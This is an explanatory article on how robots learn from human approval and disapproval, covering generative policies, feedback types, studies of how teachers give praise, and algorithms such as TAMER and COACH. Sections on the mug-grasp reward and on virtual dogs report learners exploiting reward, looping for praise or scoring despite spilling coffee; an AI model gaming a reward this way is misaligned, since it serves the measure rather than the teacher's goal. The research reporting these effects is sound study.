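# How robots learn from approval and disapproval: adjusting a generative model from live human feedback

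## What does it mean for a robot to learn from "good" and "bad"?

Robot learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person, called the teacher, judges what a robot does, and an algorithm uses those judgements to change the robot's later behaviour. The judgement may be a spoken "good", a thumbs-down on a screen or a score out of ten. These are all evaluative feedback, which grades what the robot just did without specifying what it should have done instead. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes feedback from guidance by timing. Smiling at a robot after it has turned towards the food is feedback, while proposing the turn beforehand is guidance.

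A teacher who works this way doesn't need to know how to program or steer a robot. People also teach each other this way, usually in combination with other methods. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues describe a tennis lesson in which the coach shows a stroke, adjusts the angle of the student's next attempt, and sometimes says whether a shot was good.

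### One round of teaching

Take a robot arm at a table with a mug on it. The arm can pick the mug up by the handle, the rim or the body, and at the moment it does so with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The teacher wants the handle. A round of teaching runs like this:

1. The robot observes the table through its cameras and reads the positions of its own joints.
2. It samples a behaviour. Half the time, this is a rim grasp.
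3. The teacher reacts, with "bad" or perhaps a 2 out of 10.
4. A learning algorithm changes the model that produced the grasp, so that behaviour that drew "bad" becomes less likely and behaviour that drew "good" becomes more likely.
5. The robot samples again from the changed model, and the teacher has something new to judge.

In step 3, the system has to recognise a reaction as a reaction. Broekens lists this among the field's open problems, and cites MINERVA, a museum tour-guide robot from 1999 that used the number of people around it as its learning signal. A button makes it clear what feedback the person meant to send, but leaves open when to ask for it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop judge, by thumbs up or down, whether a robot co-worker kept enough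 distance. Some answered whenever they liked, and others answered a prompt after every third crate. Prompting produced more answers (9.2 per person against 5.2) without measurably increasing workload, but the unprompted answers matched how safe people felt much more closely. The experiment measured only the quality of the answers; the robot did not learn from them.

Many recent robot systems infer "bad" from an intervention, when a person takes over from the robot mid-attempt, or "good" from a success mark at the end, instead of using praise or buttons. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes methods that record a penalty every time someone intervenes, and objects that these methods ignore what the person did after taking over.

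*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, defines the field partly by the way the human's signals and the robot's behaviour change each other. For example, a teacher can judge only what the robot happens to do. If the chance of a handle grasp stayed at 20% on every attempt, the chance of seeing none in five tries would be 0.8⁵, or about a third. A teacher waiting to say "good" to a handle grasp could easily get no chance to do so in a short session.

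### Policies that sample

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses actions from what it observes. The simplest kind returns one action per observation, so the same mug in the same place always gets the same grasp. This causes trouble when a task has several good solutions. If such a policy learns from a mix of handle grasps and rim grasps, it tends to return their average, which may miss the mug. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) describes this failure in robot models with a plain output layer, and adds that the robot may be physically unable to carry out the averaged action.

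A generative policy samples its behaviour from a learned probability distribution instead. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that must push a T-shaped block from below and can reach that position by going around the block to the left or right. Their policy learned both routes and committed to one on each attempt. Two of the older methods they compared it with favoured one side, and another failed to commit to either. Generative policies have since become a dominant approach to robot manipulation, according to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026). Three ways of building them matter here.

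*Diffusion* gradually turns random numbers into a movement. In training, the network sees demonstrated movements with noise added and learns to predict the noise. At run time, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise it predicts until a usable movement remains. Chi and colleagues used 100 denoising steps in training and 10 on the real robot, which let them generate a new movement in about 0.1 seconds.

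*Flow matching* also turns noise into movement, but the network learns a velocity. Let $A$ be a demonstrated sequence of actions and $\epsilon$ random noise. Training uses blends of the two, $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns which way to move from each blend to get from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the robot draws fresh noise and follows the arrows:

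$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v(A^\tau, o)$$

where $v$ is the learned velocity, $o$ the observation and $\delta$ the step size. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, take ten steps of size 0.1 and get 50 consecutive actions at once. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) gives speed as the advantage over diffusion, since flow matching needs fewer steps.

*Token prediction* generates movements the way language models generate text. A tokenizer represents movements as sequences of discrete tokens. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the tokenizer converts the finished sequence back into motion. The probability of a whole movement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the tokenizer determines both the precision and the amount of computation. With one token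 per joint per time step, 50 steps of a seven-joint arm require 350 tokens. Newer tokenizers compress the movement first to shorten the sequence.

All three techniques appear in vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and output robot actions. Black and colleagues built one VLA, π0, from a model already trained on images and text from the web, adding a smaller network that produces the actions. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters in total.

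A distribution suits feedback well because it already contains alternatives, as complete grasps that the robot can perform. Its probabilities must sum to one, so when "bad" makes grasping the rim less likely, other grasps become more likely. With a single fixed action, the algorithm would have no alternative to promote. It could move the gripper away from the rim, but "bad" doesn't specify a direction. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes diffusion and flow policies as $a = G(s, z)$, where $G$ turns a situation $s$ and a random draw $z$ into an action $a$. If training changes $G$, the same random draws produce different grasps.

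Feedback can reweight only the actions the robot samples, so a grasp with a probability near zero will almost never come up for judgement. An observer could estimate probabilities such as "handle 0.2, rim 0.5, body 0.3" by counting grasps over many attempts, but a diffusion or flow model doesn't store them as a list. *RoMAN-Flow* notes that computing the exact probability of an action in these models takes a lot of computation, which complicates any method that works by raising or lowering that probability.

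("Generative model" can also mean a robot's own model of how its observations arise; here it always means the distribution from which the robot's behaviour comes.)

### Other ways to tell a robot what to do

Evaluative feedback is one of several kinds of human input a robot can learn from. Another is the comparison, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better. The table shows an example of each kind for the mug.

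| Input | What the teacher does | What the robot can learn from it | What the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Watches a rim grasp and says "bad" | The rim is undesirable; handle against body stays open | To know a good grasp on sight |
| Comparison | Watches a rim grasp and a body grasp, and prefers the body | Body beats rim; the handle could rank anywhere | To watch two attempts and remember both |
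| Correction | Pushes the gripper from the rim over to the handle | A better action in this situation | To spot the mistake and know the fix |
| Demonstration | Steers the arm through a whole handle grasp | A full example of acceptable behaviour | To be able to do the task through the robot |
| Hand-written reward | Writes code that pays 1 when the fingers close on the handle | A score for any attempt, with nobody watching | To program, and to foresee the ways the score could mislead |

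A single piece of evaluative feedback tells the robot relatively little. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) says that such feedback gives only limited guidance towards the best policy, so the robot has to find out more by exploring, whereas corrections and demonstrations provide more information but require more from the person. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can leave less doubt about the person's goal than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can rank any two behaviours, while a demonstration bears only on behaviours with the same starting point. But the proof concerns what comparisons could reveal in total. A single answer still tells the robot very little, and Bıyık warns that a robot may need more rounds of comparisons or ratings than it would need demonstrations.

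How much effort each kind of input takes from the teacher depends on the set-up. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons ran a study with 144 people, half of whom taught an agent to land a simulated spacecraft while the other half worked on image captions. In the landing task, people took longer over comparisons than over a thumbs up or down, found them more effortful, and felt less sure of their answers. Marking the best stretch of an attempt was worst of all, which suggests that people find it much easier to grade a behaviour than to say which part of it earned the grade. Demonstrating was also easy, and participants liked it most, but they needed only four keys on a keyboard to do it.

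In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared 12 people who answered comparison questions about simulated arm movements with 12 others who had physically guided a robot to correct it. On a standard workload questionnaire, the comparison group reported a physical demand of 3.8 and the hands-on group 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for the comparison group and 24.2 for the hands-on group, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that comparing movements is physically easier than guiding the robot, but only weak evidence that it is mentally easier.

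Coroiu and colleagues describe binary ratings such as "good" and "bad" as fast and easy to give, but their low resolution means that training needs more of them. Learning from demonstrations also takes many examples. According to Bıyık, fitting a VLA to a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations, mostly collected by people steering the robot remotely, which most households can't do.

A hand-written reward can score every attempt without further work, but it is hard to write. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) observe in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) commonly assumes a well-specified reward function, which many practical applications lack. In the mug example, the code that gives a reward of 1 for fingers on the handle still gives 1 when the robot tips the coffee onto the table.

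### Letting a model stand in for the teacher

Training can take far more attempts than a person is willing to judge. A reward model, which is separate from the policy, gets around this by learning to predict the person's judgments. For example, the teacher judges some recorded mug grasps, and the reward model learns to give handle grasps high scores. The robot can then practise overnight using those scores, without the teacher present.

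*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learns to score each moment of a short clip from different types of feedback. For ratings from 1 to 10, training adjusts the network until the scores over a clip add up to roughly the rating. For comparisons, training adjusts it until the preferred clip gets the higher total. The ratings and comparisons in this study came from a program, not from people. With either type of feedback, the robot optimises a prediction of the person's judgement, so errors in the prediction affect what it learns. Live feedback can adjust the policy through a reward model or directly.

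### From Cobot to VLAs

The main early projects in training agents by human reward were Cobot (around 2001), Thomaz and Breazeal's Sophie's Kitchen (2006), and Knox and Stone's TAMER (2008). Researchers also trained agents from human comparisons, in work from *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

The large generative policies came later. RT-1 (2022), RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) predict action tokens. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) places the shift to diffusion and flow after them, with π0 in 2024 and π0.5 and GR00T N1 in 2025. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) cites newer models, including Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. These models learn mostly from imitation. π0, for example, was trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations,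 with no teacher grading its attempts.

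## What do people mean when they say "good" or "bad"?

Suppose the robot arm picks the mug up by its body, and the teacher, who wants it to use the handle, says "good". The teacher might be giving a small reward to keep the robot trying, or might mean that a body grasp is acceptable after all. If the arm dropped the mug on its last five attempts, "good" might mean "better than before". Anyone who designs a learning algorithm has to make some assumption about what feedback means, and the same feedback can produce quite different behaviour under different assumptions.

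### Reward, comment or message

The simplest assumption is that "good" is a reward, and that the robot should collect as much of it as it can. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, write the value of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

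where $f_t$ is the teacher's feedback on that action, $\pi$ is the policy the learner follows afterwards, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later feedback count for less. The learner picks the action with the highest value. This lets designers use standard reinforcement learning without any theory of what people mean. It also has a century of psychology behind it: Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, liken the tendency to repeat what is positive to gravity in physics. And when the task is a single choice, such as where to grasp a mug, a reward-maximising robot does what the teacher would expect, because it repeats whatever earned praise.

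Alternatively, "good" could be a comment that means "that was the right thing to do". The robot then uses feedback as evidence about the target policy $\pi^*$, the behaviour the teacher has in mind. After a history $h_t$ of actions and feedback, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Suppose the algorithm starts by treating the handle, rim and body as equally likely targets, and assumes the teacher gives the correct verdict nine times in ten. If the teacher says "bad" when the robot grasps the rim, the probability that the teacher wants the rim falls from 33% to 5%, and the probabilities for the handle and the body rise to 47% each. This approach is attractive because teachers only have to say whether each action was right, rather than design a system of incentives.

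The third reading is that "good" is a message the teacher chooses to help a particular learner at a particular moment. A swimming teacher praises a beginner for a clumsy stroke and criticises the same stroke a year later. Such feedback guides the learner even when the learner never gets the task fully right. The teacher is judging progress as well as correctness, but is still sincere, unlike someone who gives feedback to manipulate the robot.

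### Going in circles for praise

The reward and comment readings can lead to different behaviour when a task takes several steps. For example, suppose a dog is two steps from the house, and its owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight in gives a total reward of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Stepping forward and back forever gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so a dog that maximises praise never goes in. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a positive total reward. A learner that treats "good" as a comment on each step would learn from the same feedback to walk straight in.

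Ho and colleagues looked for these cycles in the feedback people actually give. In their task, a virtual dog had to follow a path to a house on a three-by-three grid without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats. They also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing. Given those preferences, 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that a dog could exploit by walking in circles.

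People might use treats as rewards but praise as a comment, so a slider that offers both could muddle the result. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people and two separate scales. With only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), 36 of 40 people produced a cycle, and with only words, 35 of 40 did. People seem to use even biscuits to tell the dog something. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) similarly found, in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one.

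Another possibility is that teachers start with generous praise and remove it once the learner has caught on. In two further experiments, people trained a single dog whose improvement was scripted. Their rewards for steps along the path shrank, but after seven days of perfect performance, those steps still received around +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. By then, the one six-step loop tested no longer produced a clearly positive total reward, although shorter loops might have.

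The most telling experiments used virtual dogs that learned from people's feedback. In each of three studies, 180 people pressed one of five buttons after every step, and their answers trained one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the target behaviour. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the two that inferred the behaviour to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to wander up and down the path collecting praise. Teachers didn't cut the praise in response, and in the first study they gave slightly more of it to the algorithms that were best at exploiting it. All six algorithms did learn the task when simulated teachers rewarded them only for reaching the house. The difference between the two kinds of algorithm also appeared when people taught a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

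I would be a mistake to read this as proof that people cannot set incentives, since nobody explained to them how the learner worked.

Participants could also only teach virtual learners on a small grid. Still, the study is strong evidence against feeding raw praise into a reward maximiser when the task has several steps. It is weaker evidence on whether people mean their feedback as a comment or a message. The shrinking rewards suggest that people were responding to the dog's progress, which a simple judgement of right or wrong would not reflect.

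### The same step, praised and scolded

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether a teacher's feedback depends on what the learner did before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

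After each step, the participant set a slider that started at "do nothing", which counted as 0. Punishments such as scolding lay on one side, down to −50, and praise and treats on the other, up to +50. The dog wasn't learning, because the researchers had scripted three rounds. In the first two, it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. All participants therefore judged the same first step, with only the dog's history differing:

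| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The "bad" group differed clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01), while the gap between "alright" and "good" could be due to chance. Half of the "bad" group gave +24 or more, but the group's mean was only +9.8, so some of the others must have punished a dog that had just improved. The labels may have strengthened the effect by influencing what people expected. But if feedback depended only on whether the step was right, all three groups should have given about the same answer.

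MacGlashan and colleagues describe three teaching strategies that rely on feedback of this kind. With *diminishing returns*, the teacher praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, which saves effort. With *differential feedback*, the size of the praise or blame reflects how much better or worse the behaviour has become. With *policy shaping*, the teacher praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better. (An unrelated algorithm is also called Policy Shaping.)

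They show that one quantity reproduces all three, the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the current policy does on average in the same situation:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi$ is the average value of the actions the policy chooses. In the mug example, suppose a handle grasp is worth 10, a body grasp 6 and a rim grasp 2. With the starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 4.8. After training raises the handle's probability to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.05 each, the average is 9.4.

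| Grasp | Value | Advantage at the start | Advantage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | +5.2 | +0.6 |
| Body | 6 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Rim | 2 | −2.8 | −7.4 |

The trainer praises the handle grasp less over time, which is diminishing returns. At the start, the trainer praises the handle grasp more than the body grasp, which is differential feedback. The trainer also praises the body grasp mildly at first and later criticises it, which is policy shaping. For a robot that samples its behaviour, the same grasp can therefore deserve a higher probability early in training and a lower one later. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm, COACH, on this idea.

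The dog experiment only partly fits the formula. A dog that always takes the alright route has an advantage of zero when it takes that route again, so its feedback should have been near zero, but it was −18.3. This is probably because people judge both how the step compares with the dog's past behaviour and how far it falls short of the goal. They may also lose patience with a learner that repeats a mistake.

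When people can answer in their own words, some judge a robot against the task and others against its own past performance. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a floor and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. After each video, participants wrote how they would help, which gave 204 answers. Some complained that the robot didn't even touch the box, while others noted that its aim had improved. Many wanted to add sensors or move the furniture, which they couldn't have expressed with a "good" or "bad" button. Participants couldn't intervene, so the answers show how they think about teaching, and they might act differently with a live robot.

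A teacher also has to guess what the robot has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and quick responses convinced people that it was learning, and they adapted their teaching to it. Teachers therefore give feedback suited to the robot they believe they are teaching, which may differ from the real one.

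### Guidance, encouragement and silence

People also give feedback about things that haven't happened yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which the player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Players could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging a bar with the mouse, and could click on an object to make the reward about it. The instructions said that these rewards were feedback, and that players couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

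Many players tried to guide Sophie's next action anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf. Since leaving it there is no part of baking a cake, the researchers concluded that these players meant "use this next". For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the one Sophie had last used. The learning algorithm treated every message as a reward for what had just happened, so a hint about the bowl could reinforce an irrelevant move. All but one of the players still taught Sophie the task.

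On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. This positivity bias appeared even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes, so good performance can't explain it. Some players said they thought she would learn better from praise. The researchers also suggest that people may have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

People also use praise and criticism differently. In a follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report that negative feedback concerns both what the robot just did and what it should do next. A person who says "bad" when the robot picks up the wrong object probably also wants it to put the object down. The researchers had already proposed an "undo" response, which would also show people that the robot had registered their criticism.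 According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page, agents designed around these teaching habits learn faster.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether people judge a cute robot more leniently. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them successes and half failures, and pressed "p" or "n" for positive or negative feedback as often as they liked. When the robot had a large-eyed, babyish face, they gave 2.65 positive presses for each negative one, compared with 1.71 when it had a plainer face. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The leniency towards both robots is more striking, given that half of the attempts failed. Eggers and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 17% of participants kept praising a Tetris-playing agent that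 was doing terribly.

The bias isn't universal. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, rewards and punishments almost exactly balanced, with a mean of −0.03. Those participants had to respond to every step, and the steps included every possible mistake, whereas Sophie's players could stay silent when they disapproved. Hilpert and colleagues found that some people deliberately withhold feedback to let the robot explore or to see whether it has learned, so a count of button presses doesn't capture what people meant by not pressing.

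Players in Sophie's Kitchen also gave feedback increasingly often over the first three quarters of training, and said they gave more once they realised it was working. This need not contradict diminishing returns, because Ho and colleagues required an answer every time and recorded its size. A teacher could well give feedback more often while praising each success a little less.

### A thumb or a number

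A number can express how good an action was, but people may not use numbers consistently. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers clicked "good" or "bad", and the rest chose a number from 0 to 10. The researchers showed the same 100 clips twice without saying so.

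Even on an easy task, people who gave binary answers reversed about a quarter of their verdicts, agreeing with themselves 76.3% of the time. People who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The two-point allowance is generous, but it isn't enough to explain the result, because random scores would fall within two points about 40% of the time. Random binary answers would agree half the time. Scoring took hardly any longer, and the two kinds of answer did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the true quality of the robot's actions.

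Scores varied more between people than binary answers did. On average, a scorer's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers, compared with 58% for binary answers. One person may give a 6 where another gives a 9. Yu and colleagues addressed this with a filter called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a "good" group and a "bad" group. It puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two further apart, then uses the score's position within that group to decide how strongly it counts. A 6 from a lenient scorer who never goes below 6 can then count as "bad".

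The researchers trained a separate model on each participant's answers and ran each model ten times on the real robot. A perfect run earned 14 points. With STEADY, models trained on scores earned on average 4.2 points more than models trained on binary answers and 5.1 points more than models trained on unfiltered scores. Unfiltered scores therefore worked slightly worse than a plain "good" or "bad", and the extra detail in a score helped only after the software had adjusted for how each person used the scale. All of this feedback came from recorded clips, so the experiment doesn't show how scores would change as a teacher watched a robot improve in person.

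Even teachers who agree on the goal give partial credit differently. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which players look for three cards that match or differ in the right ways. Everyone knew the correct answer. Scores averaged 9.87 for successes and 4.20 for failures, but the scores for failures varied widely. Nine people gave partial credit only for choosing some of the correct cards, seven only for satisfying some of the game's matching rules, and 20 for both.

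The researchers then extended each person's scoring habits to new games and trained models on the results. Some sensible strategies produced significantly better models than others, and knowing about machine learning didn't help people choose a better one. Binary answers would hide these differences, but they would also label both a near miss and a hopeless attempt "bad". A scale with a moderate number of steps may be a reasonable compromise, because *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that both too few and too many rating levels can hurt learning. Its participants also found ratings less demanding and less frustrating than comparisons.

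### Reactions nobody meant as feedback

People tend to forget to press the feedback buttons when they are busy with their own task. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a robotics researcher at Yale, describes a study in which people played Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could rate its play. They gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Reminders phrased as "so we can be a better team" didn't get more responses than reminders phrased around the robot, but with the team wording, people felt that their feedback was more useful.

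People's facial expressions provide feedback without any extra work on their part. In an earlier online version of the game, Candon's team used facial reactions, gaze and head position to predict, "decently well", which behaviour each player preferred in their partner. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life. A simple system would record her expression as "bad", though it had nothing to do with her partner. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, reports that models predict preferences more accurately when they also use information about the situation.

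Brain signals raise a similar problem. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic change in activity when a person notices an error, but the error may be the person's own. Actions can be easier to interpret. Someone who puts aside an object that the robot has just handed over probably didn't need it yet. Candon's more recent work combines such actions with "good job" and "bad job" buttons. She suggests asking for a button press when the person visibly reacts, so that the person decides what the reaction meant.

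## How does an algorithm turn a reaction into a lesson?

When a teacher presses "good" after a handle grasp, the robot receives a number, such as +1, and the time of the press. An algorithm has to work out which movement the teacher meant, what the feedback implies about that movement, and how far to change the robot's behaviour. Researchers developed the main ways of doing this between 2008 and 2017, in four algorithms called TAMER, Advise, SABL and COACH. All four choose from a short list of actions, and researchers tested them in games, in grid worlds and on wheeled robots. Nobody designed them for policies the size of a VLA, but several of their ideas reappear in systems from 2025 and 2026.

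### TAMER: predicting the teacher

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed that the learner should predict how the teacher will react to each possible action, and then take the action with the best prediction. Let $\hat H(s,a)$ be the predicted feedback for action $a$ in situation $s$. In the simplest version, it is a weighted sum of features $x(s,a)$ that describe the situation and the action, with weights $w$. Whenever the teacher gives feedback $h$, the algorithm corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

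$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,x(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The next action is the one with the highest $\hat H$.

In the mug example, all three predictions start at zero. "Bad" pushes the prediction for the rim below zero, so the robot tries the handle or the body next. "Good" for the handle raises its prediction above the others, and the robot keeps choosing it. The robot never experiments on purpose. Knox and Stone (2009) found in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that it usually doesn't need to, because a teacher who dislikes an action can punish it until another action has a higher prediction. But if the teacher praises a body grasp before the robot has tried the handle, the robot will keep grasping the body until the teacher objects.

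TAMER chooses each step using only the predicted human reaction to that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, because a reward such as winning a game may arrive long after the move that earned it. Knox and Stone argue that a human teacher has already thought about the consequences when judging a move, so adding up future praise would count them twice. Ignoring future praise amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero in the previous section's formula for a reward-maximising learner. It also stops the dog from walking in circles for praise, since praise for later steps doesn't affect its choice.

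A short-sighted learner makes more work for the teacher. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that such a learner needs feedback on which way to turn at each corner, while one that plans ahead could learn from approval at the goal. Knox and Stone had built a version that plans ahead, but it had worked only in a grid world with 30 positions.

In the Tetris experiment, nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the learner by pressing one key for positive feedback and another for negative. After two practice runs, each person trained a fresh learner, which on average cleared 65.89 lines by its third game. The closest comparable program without a teacher took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Human feedback made early learning very fast, but programs that trained for longer eventually did far better. A genetic algorithm reached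 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the small, fixed-size updates limited the learner, and perhaps also the model, a weighted sum of 22 features such as column heights and holes.

### Which movement did the teacher mean?

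In Tetris, the learner placed less than one piece per second, so it was easy to tell which placement the teacher was judging. A robot that picks a new action several times a second will already be doing something else by the time the teacher presses the button. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Deciding which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to is called the credit assignment problem.

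TAMER spreads the feedback over recent actions according to how likely each one is to be its target. If $f(x)$ is the assumed probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In a second test, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press came just as an action ended, that action got no credit, because nobody reacts that quickly. The action before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each. The algorithm then combined these actions, weighted by their share of the credit, and made one correction to the mixture.

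Over the first five attempts, the cars with human teachers did better on average than the two versions of a standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone had tuned for the task. After that, the version tuned for 20 attempts did about as well as the human-taught cars. Cars with the best five teachers beat both versions throughout, while cars with the worst five did somewhat worse than the stronger version.

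This method handles slow reactions, but it can't recognise hints about the next action, such as those that many players gave in Sophie's Kitchen.

A real robot adds further delays. Knox and colleagues applied TAMER to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid that could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, depending on the distance and direction of an object that the teacher moved around the room. Knox was the only teacher, and used two buttons on a presentation remote to send +1 or −1. Nexi learned five behaviours, one at a time:

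| Behaviour | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|
| Go to the object | 27.3 |
| Stop about two feet from it | 9.5 |
| Turn away from it | 5.9 |
| Swing from side to side unless the object is in front | 4.7 |
| Move away as if the object were a repelling magnet | 7.3 |

The first behaviour took longest to teach, partly because Knox had more practice and a better teaching strategy for the later ones, and one of the robot's faults had been fixed by then. Most failures happened because the robot wasn't doing what Knox thought it was. Nexi needed a moment to speed up after each change of action, so the software could credit Knox's feedback to an action that wasn't yet visible. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give Knox time to see it. At other times the object left the range of the tracking cameras and Nexi kept responding to its last known position, a problem the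 researchers solved with an alarm. Knox and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone had taught a robot purely through free-form human reward. The experiment shows that the same algorithm can learn different behaviours from different feedback, but not whether someone without Knox's expertise could teach them.

### Learning from pixels in 15 minutes

Early versions of TAMER used a few features that researchers chose by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts the teacher's feedback from images. Such a network normally needs far more data than a person can provide, so they reduced the feedback required in two ways. First, they trained part of the network to compress two 160-by-160-pixel video game frames into 100 numbers, which required no human feedback. Second, they stored all the feedback and repeatedly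 trained on random samples of it. People gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, while the algorithm ran an extra update from the stored feedback every 10.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes teaching the system to play the Atari game Bowling, giving about 1,000 pieces of feedback. The algorithm assumed that a reaction came 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behavior that prompted it, so at 20 frames per second, a single reaction could apply to about 76 frames. On average, the learners passed their teachers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine learners ended up playing better than their teachers. The original TAMER, with five other teachers, learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods in the same time.

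The teachers had played only two games each before the comparison, so they were not expert players. But the result supports one of the main arguments for evaluative feedback, that people can recognise a good throw without being able to make one.

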